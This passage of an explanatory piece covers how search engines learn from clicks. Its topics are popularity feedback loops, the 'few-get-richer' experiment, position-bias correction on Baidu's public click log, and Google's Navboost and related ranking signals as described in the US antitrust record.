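| 1 | 60% and 40% | Stays the same |
| 2 | 69% and 31% | Grows |

Germano and Sobbrio prove that this holds generally. The ratio of clicks between sites with the same answer grows only if α is greater than 1, in which case traffic concentrates on the sites that started at the top. If α is below 1, the starting order eventually stops mattering.

This rich-get-richer effect is stronger than the one in the two-page example, where the order froze but the ratio of clicks settled at two to one because second place always kept its 30%. In the model with α above 1, the ratio keeps rising. Germano and Sobbrio don't estimate α from real searches, and their ranking is a smooth set of weights, whereas searchers see a list with a first place and a second place. So the condition explains when early leads would grow, but not how often they do.

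### Does a popularity ranking gather information or lose it?

Each searcher in the model knows a little about the truth, and her click reveals some of what she knows. A ranking by clicks might therefore pool the knowledge of many people, much as Lehman hoped when he described search as a kind of induction. Germano and Sobbrio test this by comparing the long-run chance that a searcher clicks a site with the true answer under a popularity ranking and under a random one.

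Ranking by popularity does better than random order when searchers are good at recognising the majority answer and don't much prefer sites that agree with them. Their clicks then tend to move accurate sites up the ranking, which helps later searchers. Popularity can still do better when searchers have a stronger preference for sites that agree with them, but only if the sites are not too accurate. When that preference is strong and nearly all the sites are right, random order can do better.

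Accurate websites can be a problem because of what Germano and Sobbrio call the "advantage of the fewer": a smaller group of sites with the same answer can attract more traffic in total than a larger group. This table shows an example with 21 sites and searchers who always recognise the majority answer (*μ* = 1), where 55% of hunches are right, *γ* is 0.33 and α is 1. The long-run share of a single wrong site comes from the paper's formula, and the shares for larger groups come from solving the same equations.

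| Wrong sites out of 21 | Their total share of clicks in random order | Their total share in the long run, ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 17% |
| 4 | 15% | Close to 0% |

When sites are listed in random order, about a third of the people with a wrong hunch choose a site that agrees with them, however many such sites there are. If there is only one, it gets all of these clicks while 20 accurate sites split the rest, so it rises in the ranking. Other people with a wrong hunch, who would otherwise have chosen a mainstream site, then click it because of its high rank, and it rises further. Its share of clicks can't go above 45%, because people with a correct hunch never click it in this version of the model.

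With four wrong sites, the same clicks are split among them, so none gets enough to rise, and the accurate sites rank above all four. So the popularity ranking does worse than random order in the first three rows and much better in the fourth. It also sends more people to accurate sites when 17 of the 21 sites are accurate than when 20 are.

A personalised engine might give two groups of searchers separate rankings. If a shared popularity ranking would have pooled good information, separating the groups cuts one off from what the other knows, and fewer people find the truth. Separation tends to help when the shared ranking would have spread bad information. It also increases the difference between what the two groups read. These results apply to questions with one right answer for everyone. A personalised ranking may well be better for someone choosing a restaurant.

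Much of Germano and Sobbrio's result depends on assuming that searchers are naive, meaning that they never treat a site's rank as evidence about the truth. Searchers who understood the system and could watch the ranking develop could infer other people's hunches from it, and might nearly always find the right answer. Real searchers can't do this, but if they have any trust bias, they don't fit the naive assumption either.

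### Cat people and dog people

The advantage of the fewer is surprising enough to need a test with real people. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) simplified the model and then built a small list sorted by clicks, which is about as close as anyone is likely to get to a search engine that ranks by clicks alone.

Germano and colleagues' model has two classes of items and three kinds of people: those who prefer one class, those who prefer the other, and those who are indifferent and choose only by rank. Moving an item up one place multiplies its chance of a click, relative to the others, by a constant *β*. They prove that the smaller class gets more of the clicks if the classes differ enough in size and most people are indifferent. In simulations of 100 searchers, this happened even when seven times as many people preferred the larger class.

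The researchers recruited 786 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 15 cents each. Participants first said whether they were a "cat person", a "dog person" or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons for photographs of cats and dogs, and chose one photograph to look at and rate. Only three or four buttons were visible without scrolling. The cat buttons started at the top of the list and the dog buttons at the bottom.

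The researchers randomly assigned about 100 people to each of eight lists. The lists contained 17, 12, 8 or 3 dogs, and the rest were cats. For each mix, one list kept its original order and the other moved the most-clicked buttons to the top as people used it.

| Dogs in the list | Dogs' share of clicks, fixed order | Dogs' share of clicks, ordered by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
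| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

In the fixed lists, 17 dogs together got more clicks than the other three. In the lists ordered by popularity, three dogs together got more than the other 17, with roughly 24% of all clicks going to each of the three and 3% to each of the 17. Participants saw a photograph only after clicking its button, so the three can't have got more clicks because their pictures were better.

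The eight dogs did slightly better than the three, which doesn't fit a simple rule that fewer is better. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in who saw which list. Dog people made up 65% of those who saw the eight-dog list but only 55% of those who saw the three-dog list. The researchers fitted their model to the data and simulated the lists with the same mix of people in each. In the simulations, the dogs' share rose steadily as their number fell, from 47% with 17 dogs to 75% with three. The comparison between 17 dogs and three doesn't need this correction, because dog people were 55% of the participants in both.

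A more serious weakness is that each list ran only once. When a list reordered itself, every click changed what the next person saw, so its 100 or so users weren't 100 independent tests. A few early clicks on dogs could have shaped the whole run, just as the first few clicks did for pages A and B. The simulations average over 1,000 runs, but they show what the model predicts, and the model's settings came from the same experiment. Running each list 20 times with different people would be a much better test. Germano and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

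In the fitted model, the estimate of *β* was 1.22, so position alone gave the top button about 44 times the pull of the bottom one (1.22 to the power of 19). Even so, the rankings partly reflected the participants' preferences. More participants preferred dogs than preferred cats, and the dogs got over half the clicks in every list that could reorder itself, although they started at the bottom. But the size of their share also depended on how many dogs there were, which had nothing to do with anyone's taste.

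Germano and colleagues think this matters for misinformation. If a government or a search engine bans some of the sites that spread false news, the people who want such news will concentrate on those that remain, which may then rise in the rankings. In the 21-site example, removing one of four wrong sites eventually raises the wrong sites' total share from almost nothing to about 14%. This may not happen on the real web, since a ban might put people off, other false sites might appear, and real engines use much more than popularity. The same effect could also help a museum with the only accurate page about a spider, if enough people are looking for it.

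### Why search traffic is more even than expected

These models suggest that search engines should send most people to a few pages. In the early 2000s, many researchers expected links to have the same effect. Engines ranked pages with many links highly, so more people found those pages and linked to them, which raised them further. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues measured this cycle in *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006) and found nearly the opposite effect.

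If people only followed links at random, a site with ten times as many inbound links as another would be expected to get about ten times as much traffic. If they only used search engines, and every search ranked the whole web by inbound links, it would be expected to get about 63 times as much. The second estimate is larger because clicks fall off steeply down a list of results, as a log of seven million AltaVista queries showed.

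Fortunato and colleagues then compared links with traffic for 28,164 sites. They chose most of the sites at random through Yahoo, added about 2,000 with very high traffic, and took the traffic figures from users of the Alexa toolbar. Traffic rose with links, but more slowly than either prediction implied. A site with ten times the links got less than ten times the traffic.

Their explanation is that a search engine ranks only the pages that match a query, not the whole web. If every search returned every page, the most-linked page on the web would get around 78,000 times as many clicks as the 1,000th most-linked, given the fall-off that Fortunato and colleagues measured. But if the two appear at the top and bottom of a list of ten matching pages, the ratio is about 43. Most searches that return one of them don't return the other at all.

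This effect is stronger when queries are more specific. Suppose each page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any given query. On average, only one of the 1,000 most-linked pages will match, and it will usually appear near the top of the results whether it ranks 1st or 900th by links. Over many different queries, all 1,000 pages therefore get similar amounts of traffic. Fortunato and colleagues used 200,000 real AltaVista queries to estimate how the number of matching pages varies, then simulated 4.5 million searches. The simulated traffic closely followed the pattern in the real data.

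The simulation assumes that a page's chance of matching a query is unrelated to how many links it has. That is doubtful, because a large encyclopedia has both many links and pages on almost everything. The traffic figures also include visits that didn't come from search, so the match between simulation and data is good evidence for the explanation but not proof. "Popular" in this study means having many links, and the simulated search engine doesn't learn from clicks.

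For these reasons, the finding doesn't contradict the models of click-based ranking. Fortunato and colleagues averaged over millions of different queries, while Germano and Sobbrio follow one query that many people repeat. Germano and Sobbrio reply that early leaders can still widen their lead within a topic. Varied queries give the museum's page about cellar spiders a chance against a newspaper's home page with a million links, because the two never compete for the same search, but they don't help it against the venomous-spider page, which appears in the same results every time.

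## Baidu's public click logs: how far the effects of position can be removed

A search engine could correct its click log for position bias before training on it, by working out how much each position adds to a page's clicks. Researchers call this unbiased learning to rank, and for years they tested it mostly on simulated clicks. In 2022, researchers at Baidu, China's largest search engine, released a log of more than a billion real searches.

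### Dividing out the position

The standard correction assumes the examination hypothesis, the same one that the film study put to the test:

P(click) = P(examined at position k) × P(attractive for the query)

Many papers call the second probability "relevance". Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prefer "attractiveness" in *CLAX*, their paper about software for modelling clicks, because the term distinguishes attraction to a snippet from satisfaction with the page after clicking.

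Suppose the engine shows a page *n* times at position *k*, people examine that position with probability eₖ, and the page attracts a fraction *a* of those who look. On average it gets n × eₖ × a clicks. If the engine counts each click as 1/eₖ clicks, the total becomes

n × eₖ × a × (1/eₖ) = n × a

and the position has dropped out. This is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that people examine the position.

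Suppose page A ranks first, where everybody examines it, and gets 30 clicks per 100 showings. Page B ranks second, where half of people examine it, and gets 20. The correction counts each click on A once and each click on B twice, which raises B's total to 40 and puts it ahead of A.

The weights can get very large. If only 2% of people examine the tenth result, each click there counts as 50, so one accidental click outweighs 49 deliberate clicks on the top result. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason, which lets some position bias back in. Weighting also can't help a page that the engine never shows, because the page has no clicks to weight.

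### Estimating how often people look

The engine doesn't know the examination probabilities, since an ordinary log doesn't record where people look. The cleanest way to estimate them is to swap results at random. If B sometimes appears first and sometimes second, its attractiveness cancels out:

(clicks per showing in second place) / (clicks per showing in first place) = (e₂ × a) / (e₁ × a) = e₂ / e₁

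If result B gets 40 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 20 in second, people examine second place half as often as first. The drawback of this experiment is that some searchers get a worse list.

An easier method uses pages that have already changed position, perhaps because the company was comparing two ranking systems. The calculation is the same, but the evidence is weaker. An engine may have moved a page up because a news event, for example, had just made it more attractive, and the method would then wrongly attribute the extra clicks to the new position.

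Expectation maximisation (EM) works from the log alone. It starts with a guess and asks what each missing click probably means. Suppose the guess is that people examine second place 50% of the time and that B attracts 40% of those who look. For a search in which nobody clicked B:

- P(examined, given no click) = 0.5 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 37.5%
- P(attractive, given no click) = 0.4 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 25%

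In the searches where someone clicked B, both probabilities are 100%. Averaging over B's 20 clicks and 80 non-clicks gives new estimates of 50% and 40%, which match the guess, so the method stops.

EM would also have stopped at 40% and 50%, or at any other pair of probabilities that multiply to 20%. B's click rate in second place can't separate the quality of the page from the effect of its position. EM also needs data on B, or on similar pages, in other positions.

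### What Baidu released

Companies rarely publish what people search for, so real click data were scarce. *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes how earlier researchers simulated clicks on a public set of graded pages, using the same assumptions about behaviour as the correction they wanted to test. A correction built on the examination hypothesis worked well in these tests because the simulated clicks followed that hypothesis. The only earlier public set with real clicks, from the Chinese search engine Sogou, had just 100 graded queries for testing.

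The new dataset, Baidu-ULTR, has two parts:

- **The interaction log** covers 1.2 billion search sessions that Baidu sampled at random in April 2022. It records 18 kinds of behaviour, including clicks, skips and dwell time, and eight features of how each result appeared, such as its position and height on the screen. To protect privacy, Baidu replaced the words with code numbers and kept the dictionary secret.
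- **The relevance labels** cover 397,572 pairs of a query and a page, from 7,008 queries. Raters with an 80-page guideline graded each page from 0 ("bad") to 4 ("perfect"). They graded 55% of the pages "bad" and only 714 "perfect".

Zou and colleagues trained a model on the raw clicks and compared it with four models that corrected for position. They scored each ranking by discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up points for the top ten results:

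DCG = Σ Gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here Gᵢ is the points for the grade of the page in position *i*. Giving the five grades 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 points closely reproduces the published score for a random order. With those values, a page with grade 3 adds 7 points in first place and 3.5 in third.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024), the model trained on raw clicks scored 6.17 and the best correction scored 6.24, a disappointing result for a method that had done so well in simulations. Oddly, a random ordering of the graded pages scored 6.69, better than every trained model.

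### Better at predicting clicks, hardly better at ranking

Hager and colleagues redid the comparison and found that more than a fifth of the results in the log were placeholders, such as a box of other people's searches or an entry with no title. The original test of inverse weighting had also used examination probabilities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's log.

The researchers removed the placeholders and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. Four ways of estimating position bias gave broadly similar results, and all showed attention falling steeply from the top of the page. The researchers then compared six corrected models with three uncorrected ones, using three sets of page features. The next table shows some of the results for the best-performing features, which came from a language model they had trained themselves.

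| Method | Corrects for position | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | DCG on relevance labels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Raw clicks, one result at a time | No | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse weighting | Yes | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | Yes | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM (a form of EM) | Yes | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Raw clicks, comparing results in a list | No | not given | 8.23 |
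| The same, with a correction | Yes | not given | 8.22 |
| BM25 | Uses no clicks | not given | 9.54 |

All three corrections in the upper part of the table predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model, so they captured something real about how people use the page. But their rankings agreed with the raters about as much as the uncorrected model's did, and inverse weighting's agreed slightly less. The gains were also small or absent with the other two sets of features.

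Switching from single results to comparisons between results improved the score by about 0.7, roughly six times as much as the best correction. This fits the Cornell finding that clicks are more reliable as comparisons than as grades.

The last row has the worst result for click-based training, because BM25 with its default settings beat every model that Hager and colleagues trained on clicks. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for the page's length. Some of the click-trained models even had the BM25 score as an input. The best of them reached only 7.81, so training on clicks had made the ranking worse than using BM25 alone.

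The researchers also trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million examples, in case the correction needed to come earlier in the process. The best one used raw clicks and compared results in a list, and it scored 8.48. Adding inverse weighting lowered its score to 7.45. One correction raised a weaker model's score from 7.25 to 7.46, but it's hard to see a pattern in these results.

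Other teams have had higher scores. The winning entry in a 2023 competition on the Baidu data, *Multi-Feature Integration for Perception-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2023), scored 10.05 to 10.25 on a subset of the labels. It corrected for other features of the display as well as position, which *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) also tried. The approach makes sense because a large picture can attract attention anywhere on the page. But Hager and colleagues point out that the competitors didn't compare their entries with uncorrected versions, so it's unclear from the scores how much the correction contributed.

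### Why the raters and the clicks disagreed

The log clearly contains position bias, so the corrections had something to remove. One likely reason they didn't help is that the test data was very different from the training data. Nearly all the clicks were on the first ten results, because only 1.1% of the sessions showed more. The raters also graded pages from much further down, at intervals of 30 as far as position 990. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training log.

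This could also explain much of BM25's success. Nearly every page in the top ten already contains the words of the query, so matching words are little help in predicting which of those pages people will click. A model trained on these pages may learn to give matching words little weight. But they become very useful when it has to rank pages from position 600, many of which have little to do with the query. If this is right, the comparison with BM25 reflects the choice of test pages more than the value of clicks. A fairer test would have raters grade the same ten results that people saw, and Hager and colleagues call for clicks on the graded queries.

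Another possibility is that searchers and raters want different things, since a rater can only guess why someone typed the query. The guideline can also be wrong. Zou and colleagues admit that it generally gives more weight to timeliness than to authority, although people with medical questions may care more about accuracy. So a model that disagrees with the raters isn't necessarily worse for searchers.

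Finally, real behaviour may be more complicated than the examination hypothesis allows. The hypothesis leaves out trust bias, for example, and the effect of poor neighbouring results that appeared when the Cornell researchers reversed the order. Hager and colleagues doubt that this is enough to cancel all the benefit of correcting for position, because the simple correction still helped somewhat in simulations with more complex behaviour.

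### A live test at an online shop

Besides improving rankings, a correction could weaken the feedback loop, so that early leaders stop gaining clicks from their position. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* on customers of Zalando, an online fashion shop. They added a small component to the ranking model to learn the effect of position during training. When the model ranked products for customers, they gave this component the same fixed value for every item.

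For several weeks, some customers saw the old ranking and others saw the corrected one. With the correction, the top six products were on average 5.7% less popular, measured by recent interactions. Customers' activity spread over slightly more of the catalogue, and neither engagement nor financial results changed significantly.

A drop in popularity is weak evidence by itself, because showing products at random would lower it far more. In tests on old data, giving the position component more freedom reduced popularity by almost 15% but also made the ranking less relevant. The live result is more convincing because customers seem to have found the corrected ranking about as useful as the old one. A correction may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve a ranking in the short run, at least in a shop where many products are about equally good.

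### When a model can tell position from relevance

Many companies use a two-tower model like the one in the table, including Airbnb and the Russian search engine Yandex. It consists of two neural networks. The first gives each page a relevance score γ, based on features such as its words, and the second gives each position *k* a score θₖ. The model adds them to predict a click:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ + γ))

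After training, the engine discards the position network and ranks pages by γ alone. (Adding scores inside this formula isn't quite the same as multiplying two probabilities, but the purpose is the same.)

This only works if the model has put the right amount of credit in each network. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when that is possible. Suppose A always ranks first and gets clicks in 30% of searches, while B always ranks second and gets clicks in 20%. If we set the score for first place to 0, both rows of this table fit the log perfectly:

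| Score for second place | A's relevance | B's relevance | Better page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | −1.39 | A |
| −0.98 | −0.85 | −0.41 | B |

A few hundred searches with B on top would probably be enough to distinguish between the two rows. If B gets clicks in about 40% of them, the second row is right, and if it gets clicks in 20%, the first row is right. More searches in the original order, even a billion, wouldn't show which row is right.

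The engine needs only enough swaps to link the positions in a chain, so that one page has appeared in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on. It doesn't have to try every page in every position.

Similar pages can also replace swaps. Suppose a wrong model adds an amount Δ₁ to the score for first place and subtracts it from the relevance of every page shown there, and does the same with Δ₂ for second place. None of its predictions change. But if a page that appeared first closely resembles one that appeared second, the model can't give them very different relevance scores. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that

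|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L × (distance between the two pages' features)

where L is the most that a relevance score can change per unit of distance. There is a factor of 2 because both the true scores and the wrong ones can change by that much. As the pages get more alike, Δ₁ and Δ₂ have to become equal, and an equal shift in every position doesn't affect the ranking.

If engineers give the model more features, any two pages look less alike, so it is harder to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. But with fewer features, the model may not capture some of what makes people click.

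### How a good ranker can train a worse one

Earlier studies had reported that two-tower models got worse as the search engine that produced the click log got better, which would be a problem for any company that keeps improving its engine. *Unidentified and Confounded?* shows that this need not happen. If the model can represent people's true click probabilities, and the log is varied enough to separate position from relevance, the ranking quality of the engine that produced the log makes no difference.

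A new model can overestimate position bias when the old ranker used information that the new model lacks. Suppose the old ranker used data on websites' reputations and put reputable sites first. People click these sites often, partly because they recognise them. The new model has the sites' positions but no data on their reputations, so it attributes the effect of reputation to position. It then corrects too much for position and overestimates the relevance of pages lower down.

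Training adjusts each position's score until the model's errors at that position average to zero, with each page weighted by how often the old ranker showed it there. These weights don't matter if the model makes no systematic errors. But if the old ranker kept putting pages the model misjudges in the same way at the same position, that position's score shifts to cancel the errors.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke checked this in simulations based on 31,531 queries from Bing. In one, the old ranker used 136 features of each page and the new model got only 100 of them. The estimates of position bias were wrong, and they got worse as the old ranker showed pages in random order less often. The same thing happened when the old ranker put the least relevant pages first. So the errors come from sorting pages consistently by information the new model doesn't have, which a good ranker does very well.

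Some earlier studies probably exaggerated the problem. They simulated a good search engine by sorting pages by the raters' grades, which gave the old ranker information that no real model could fully recover from the features.

In the simulations, giving more weight to pages in positions where they rarely appeared removed most of the extra distortion. This weighting didn't help when the old ranker never varied its order, and it can't correct errors that come from the model itself. The tests used only simulated searchers, who clicked exactly as a two-tower model assumes.

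The same mechanism could partly explain why the corrections did so little on Baidu's log. Baidu's own ranker presumably used much more information about each page than the coded titles and summaries in the public data provide. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the dataset doesn't include the ranker's scores, which Hager and colleagues recommend adding to future releases.

### What remains after position is gone

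Suppose an engine could remove position bias perfectly. In the raw clicks, the museum's page about cellar spiders led "The most venomous spider in your home" by 30 to 20. The correction puts the venomous-spider page ahead by 40% to 30%. This is right in the sense that more people would click that page if both had the same position.

But the correction can't show why people who see B click it. Suppose only 30% of them would click if the title were calmer. The alarming title then raises B's clicks from 30 to 40 per 100 showings in first place, and from 15 to 20 in second place. Dividing by the examination probability gives 40% in both places, so the title's whole effect still counts as relevance. Randomly swapping the results would give the same 40%. In this case, position bias had hidden part of the title's effect, and removing the bias makes the ranking worse for anyone who wants to know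 whether the spider is dangerous.

An engineer could try to treat alarming words like position, by moving them from the relevance network to the one that handles position. But they couldn't tell from the log which words alarm people without informing them. "Venomous", for example, is useful in the title of a page about a venomous spider.

Some click models go a step further and separate attractiveness from satisfaction. *CLAX* includes several that build on the cascade model, which assumes that people read from the top, click the first attractive result and stop. The dynamic Bayesian network adds what happens after a click. If the page satisfies the person, she stops searching. If it doesn't, she may continue down the list or give up. The engine can then rank pages by

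P(attractive) × P(satisfied, given a click)

In the spider search, the woman opened the venomous-spider page, came back and clicked the museum's page. The model treats the second click as evidence that the first page didn't satisfy her. Suppose it estimates, over many searches, that the venomous-spider page satisfies 50% of the people who click it and the museum's page satisfies 80%. Their scores are then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so the museum's page moves back to the top despite the other page's alarming title.

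Some evidence suggests that cascade-type models rank well. On part of the Baidu data, they agreed with the relevance labels about as well as the stronger methods from the 2024 study. But not all of these models include satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that including it helped. Again, the best models at predicting clicks weren't always the best at ranking.

The model infers satisfaction from what people do next, and someone who stops clicking may have given up. Bing's researchers found that dwell time can help with this. But even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't measure truth, because someone who believes a false page has no reason to keep looking. If the venomous-spider page convinced 80% of its readers that they had a dangerous spider in the bathroom, and those readers all stopped searching, its score would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and it would rank above the museum's page again.

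## Google's click systems in the antitrust record

Baidu's public dataset contains clicks but reveals little about the ranker behind them. The record of *United States v. Google* contains slides, emails and sworn testimony about how Google turned clicks into rankings, but redactions hide most of the formulas, and the record includes no log that outsiders could use to check the descriptions.

Much of the account comes from the testimony of two engineers. Eric Lehman worked on search quality at Google for about 17 years and left in November 2022. He testified as a government witness, although one of Google's lawyers represented him and his wife worked at YouTube, which Google owns (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7 (Afternoon Session)*, 2023). Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search and Lehman's former supervisor, testified for Google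 a month later (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023).

### A table of past clicks

The record describes Navboost more fully than any other click system. Navboost measures how often people click a given page after a given query, using the latest 13 months of activity. Nayak called it a query-to-document table, according to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). ("Document" is Google's word for a web page.) Google can look up a query to find the pages people clicked, or look up a page to find the queries that led to it. It can also separate the counts by location and device type.

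For the spider search, part of the table might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Query | Device | Page | Clicks in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| are cellar spiders dangerous | Phone | The most venomous spider in your home | 4,100 |
| are cellar spiders dangerous | Phone | Museum's species page | 3,000 |
| are cellar spiders dangerous | Computer | Museum's species page | 1,900 |
| cellar spider bite | Phone | Museum's species page | 700 |

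Lehman called Navboost a "memorization system" in testimony that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in its remedies decision. The description fits, because a table like this only holds what earlier searchers did. It has no row for a query that nobody has typed, and it can't help a page that nobody has clicked. Clicks from a page's lucky start drop out after 13 months, but if the page has stayed at the top, the newer clicks have the same position bias.

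A related system called Glue covers other parts of the results page, such as pictures and maps. Both systems depend on a huge amount of traffic. The court found that Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years.

It's less clear what counts as a click. Nayak described Navboost in terms of frequency. According to notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who spent many years developing Navboost, mentioned it while describing signals based on how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Navboost may therefore treat long and short visits differently, but the public documents don't show how.

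### The signals around it

Navboost is one of many signals, meaning pieces of information that help to score a page. Google uses more than 100 raw signals, such as how often a word appears on a page, and combines them into a smaller number of top-level signals. It then combines those into a final score. Nayak explained that a top-level signal adds up the logarithms of raw signals, each with its own weight:

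top-level signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

If one of the raw signals is a count of clicks, the logarithm weakens the feedback loop. In the earlier thousand-search example, the first page's lead doubled from 120 clicks to 240, but the difference between the logarithms stays at about 0.59 because the ratio hasn't changed. The first page keeps its undeserved advantage, but it no longer grows just because more people have searched. The notes don't show which click counts Google treats this way.

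The main systems in the record work roughly as follows:

| System | What it does | Main evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Looks up past clicks for a query and a page | 13 months of logs |
| RankBrain | Produces a ranking signal by machine learning | Logs, as of 2020 |
| RankEmbed | Compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of a page | A small sample of logs, plus raters' scores |
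| DeepRank | Uses a language model to produce ranking signals | Logs, as of 2020 |
| Topicality (T*) | Estimates how well a page matches the query | Links, words on the page and clicks |
| Quality (Q*) | Estimates how trustworthy a page is | Mostly the page itself and links to it |

RankEmbed can help where Navboost has no row to look up. It turns the query and the page into lists of numbers and multiplies them together, a calculation called a dot product. In a toy version with two numbers, the first might stand for spiders and the second for danger. Someone asks whether daddy longlegs are poisonous, and the query becomes (0.9, 0.4). The museum's page, which calls the animal a cellar spider, becomes (0.8, 0.5), and a page about caring for a spider plant becomes (0.1, 0.2):

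- Museum's page: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92
- Spider plant page: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.17

The museum's page ranks highest even though it doesn't contain the words "daddy longlegs". The real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

At the 2023 trial, Nayak said that RankEmbedBERT, a later version of RankEmbed, had been particularly helpful with rare queries, which search engineers call the long tail. In the 2025 call, he said that RankEmbed could perform poorly on them. Both may be true, because the later version handles language better, and a system can improve a lot on hard queries and still do badly on many of them.

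Kim said that Google's engineers design nearly every signal other than RankBrain and DeepRank by hand. They look at the data, fit a curve that typically rises and then levels off, and choose the thresholds themselves. On such a curve, going from 10 clicks to 100 might matter a great deal, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 hardly at all. Kim said they use this laborious method so that when something breaks, they can find the part that needs fixing. Google has also tried to split DeepRank's output into pieces that resemble the older signals.

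A leak of internal Google documents in 2024 settled less than many people hoped. Kim said the documents left out these curves and the thresholds, which someone would need to work out how much clicks matter. The documents did name parts of the ranking system and fields of data. A field named for the number of long clicks on a page, for example, would be good evidence that Google has a place to store that number, but it wouldn't show whether a live ranking system uses it or how much weight it gets.

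### How much data RankEmbed needed

The record contains three descriptions of RankEmbed's training data:

- **One month.** In the January 2025 call, Nayak said that Google had trained it on a sample from a single month of searches.
- **Seventy days.** The court, relying mainly on Nayak's testimony from 2023, described a percentage of 70 days of logs together with raters' scores. A redaction hides the percentage.
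- **One hundredth.** Lehman testified that it used a hundredth of the data that Google had needed for earlier ranking models, and gave better results.

The first two figures don't match, but they may describe different versions. The court was writing about both RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT, and Google retrains these models to keep them up to date. The figures also don't show how many searches Google used, because both refer to samples. If Lehman was comparing against a model trained on all 13 months of logs, a hundredth would be about four days of searches. That could be a 6% sample of 70 days or a 13% sample of one month.

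Google had a reason to stress how little data it needed. In 2023, the government argued that Google's huge volume of searches protected it from competition, so a model that needed little data helped the defence. In 2025, Google was resisting proposals to make it share data, and Nayak used the single month to suggest how much a rival could do with a small amount. Lehman's figure supports the same general point, though he was the government's witness. The exact period matters less for understanding RankEmbed than the fact that it learned from raters' scores as well as clicks.

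### Extracting value judgments

Raters' grades also help Google interpret clicks. The slide "Extracting Value Judgments" in Google's *Logging & Ranking* covers the method described earlier, in which engineers use a few results of known quality to interpret the rest of the log.

For example, to see how this could work for quick returns, suppose raters have graded 1,000 results, 400 good and 600 bad, and each has received one click. Suppose also that people came back within a minute from 30% of the good results and 60% of the bad ones.

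| | Good results | Bad results | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick return | 120 | 360 | 25% |
| No quick return | 280 | 240 | 54% |

Before looking at behaviour, an engineer would give any of these results a 40% chance of being good. A quick return lowers that to 25%, and a longer visit raises it to 54%. The engineer can use these figures to estimate the quality of results that no rater has seen. A single visit is still very weak evidence, since nearly half of the longer visits were to bad pages.

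Lehman testified that the length of a visit had only a fairly weak correlation with relevance. He gave the examples of people who return quickly because they have found a telephone number, and videos that can hold people for five minutes because the presenter keeps asking them to subscribe. People who open several results in different browser tabs make the timings even harder to interpret.

The method can also spread raters' mistakes. If raters give good grades to pages with false information, and those pages hold people's attention, the engineer will learn to treat attention as a sign of quality. The mistake will then affect results that raters never saw.

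When Lehman gave the talk in 2020, people at Google had been working on interpreting user behaviour for more than 15 years. He told his colleagues that even a slight improvement would bring benefits a billion times over the next day, but that more complicated results pages were making behaviour harder to interpret.

One answer was to design the page so that users' behaviour would be easier to interpret. In the Google presentation *Google is magical*, Lehman compared two information cards about animals that opened fully when tapped. The preview on one card showed what it contained, so a tap meant that the person wanted an overview and the animal's classification, but people couldn't tell what the other card would show, so tapping it meant very little. Lehman thought that Google's plain list of links had helped to make its results good, because a click on a plain list is easy to interpret.

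Titles and snippets matter for the same reason. Lehman testified that if Google showed only ten results numbered 1 to 10, clicks would be random and meaningless. At the trial, a government lawyer showed him a 2018 slide in which someone else had described the process as a "virtuous cycle", and suggested that happy users produce better data. Lehman disagreed. He said the better data come from people knowing what they are clicking on, and their happiness is a side benefit. He also couldn't see why better results would lead to better previews, so he didn't understand the term "cycle".

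### Statements about clicks, and who heard them

Google's documents contain statements about clicks that seem to contradict each other, even though one person, Lehman, was behind all the internal presentations in this table. The presentations' dates come from the exhibit list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023).

| Date | Speaker and audience | Statement | Apparent purpose |
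|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Lehman, to a meeting of search staff | Google hardly looks at documents and looks at people instead | To make the case for teaching machines to understand language |
| October 2017 | Lehman, to colleagues | People's actions "teach us about the world" | To encourage designs that produce informative clicks |
| November 2018 | Lehman, to researchers starting to work on search | The link between behaviour and quality is "tenuous" | To warn them about the limits of experiments on live traffic |
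| May 2020 | Lehman, to the logging team | Learning from logs is the main mechanism behind ranking | To cheer the team up and win its support |
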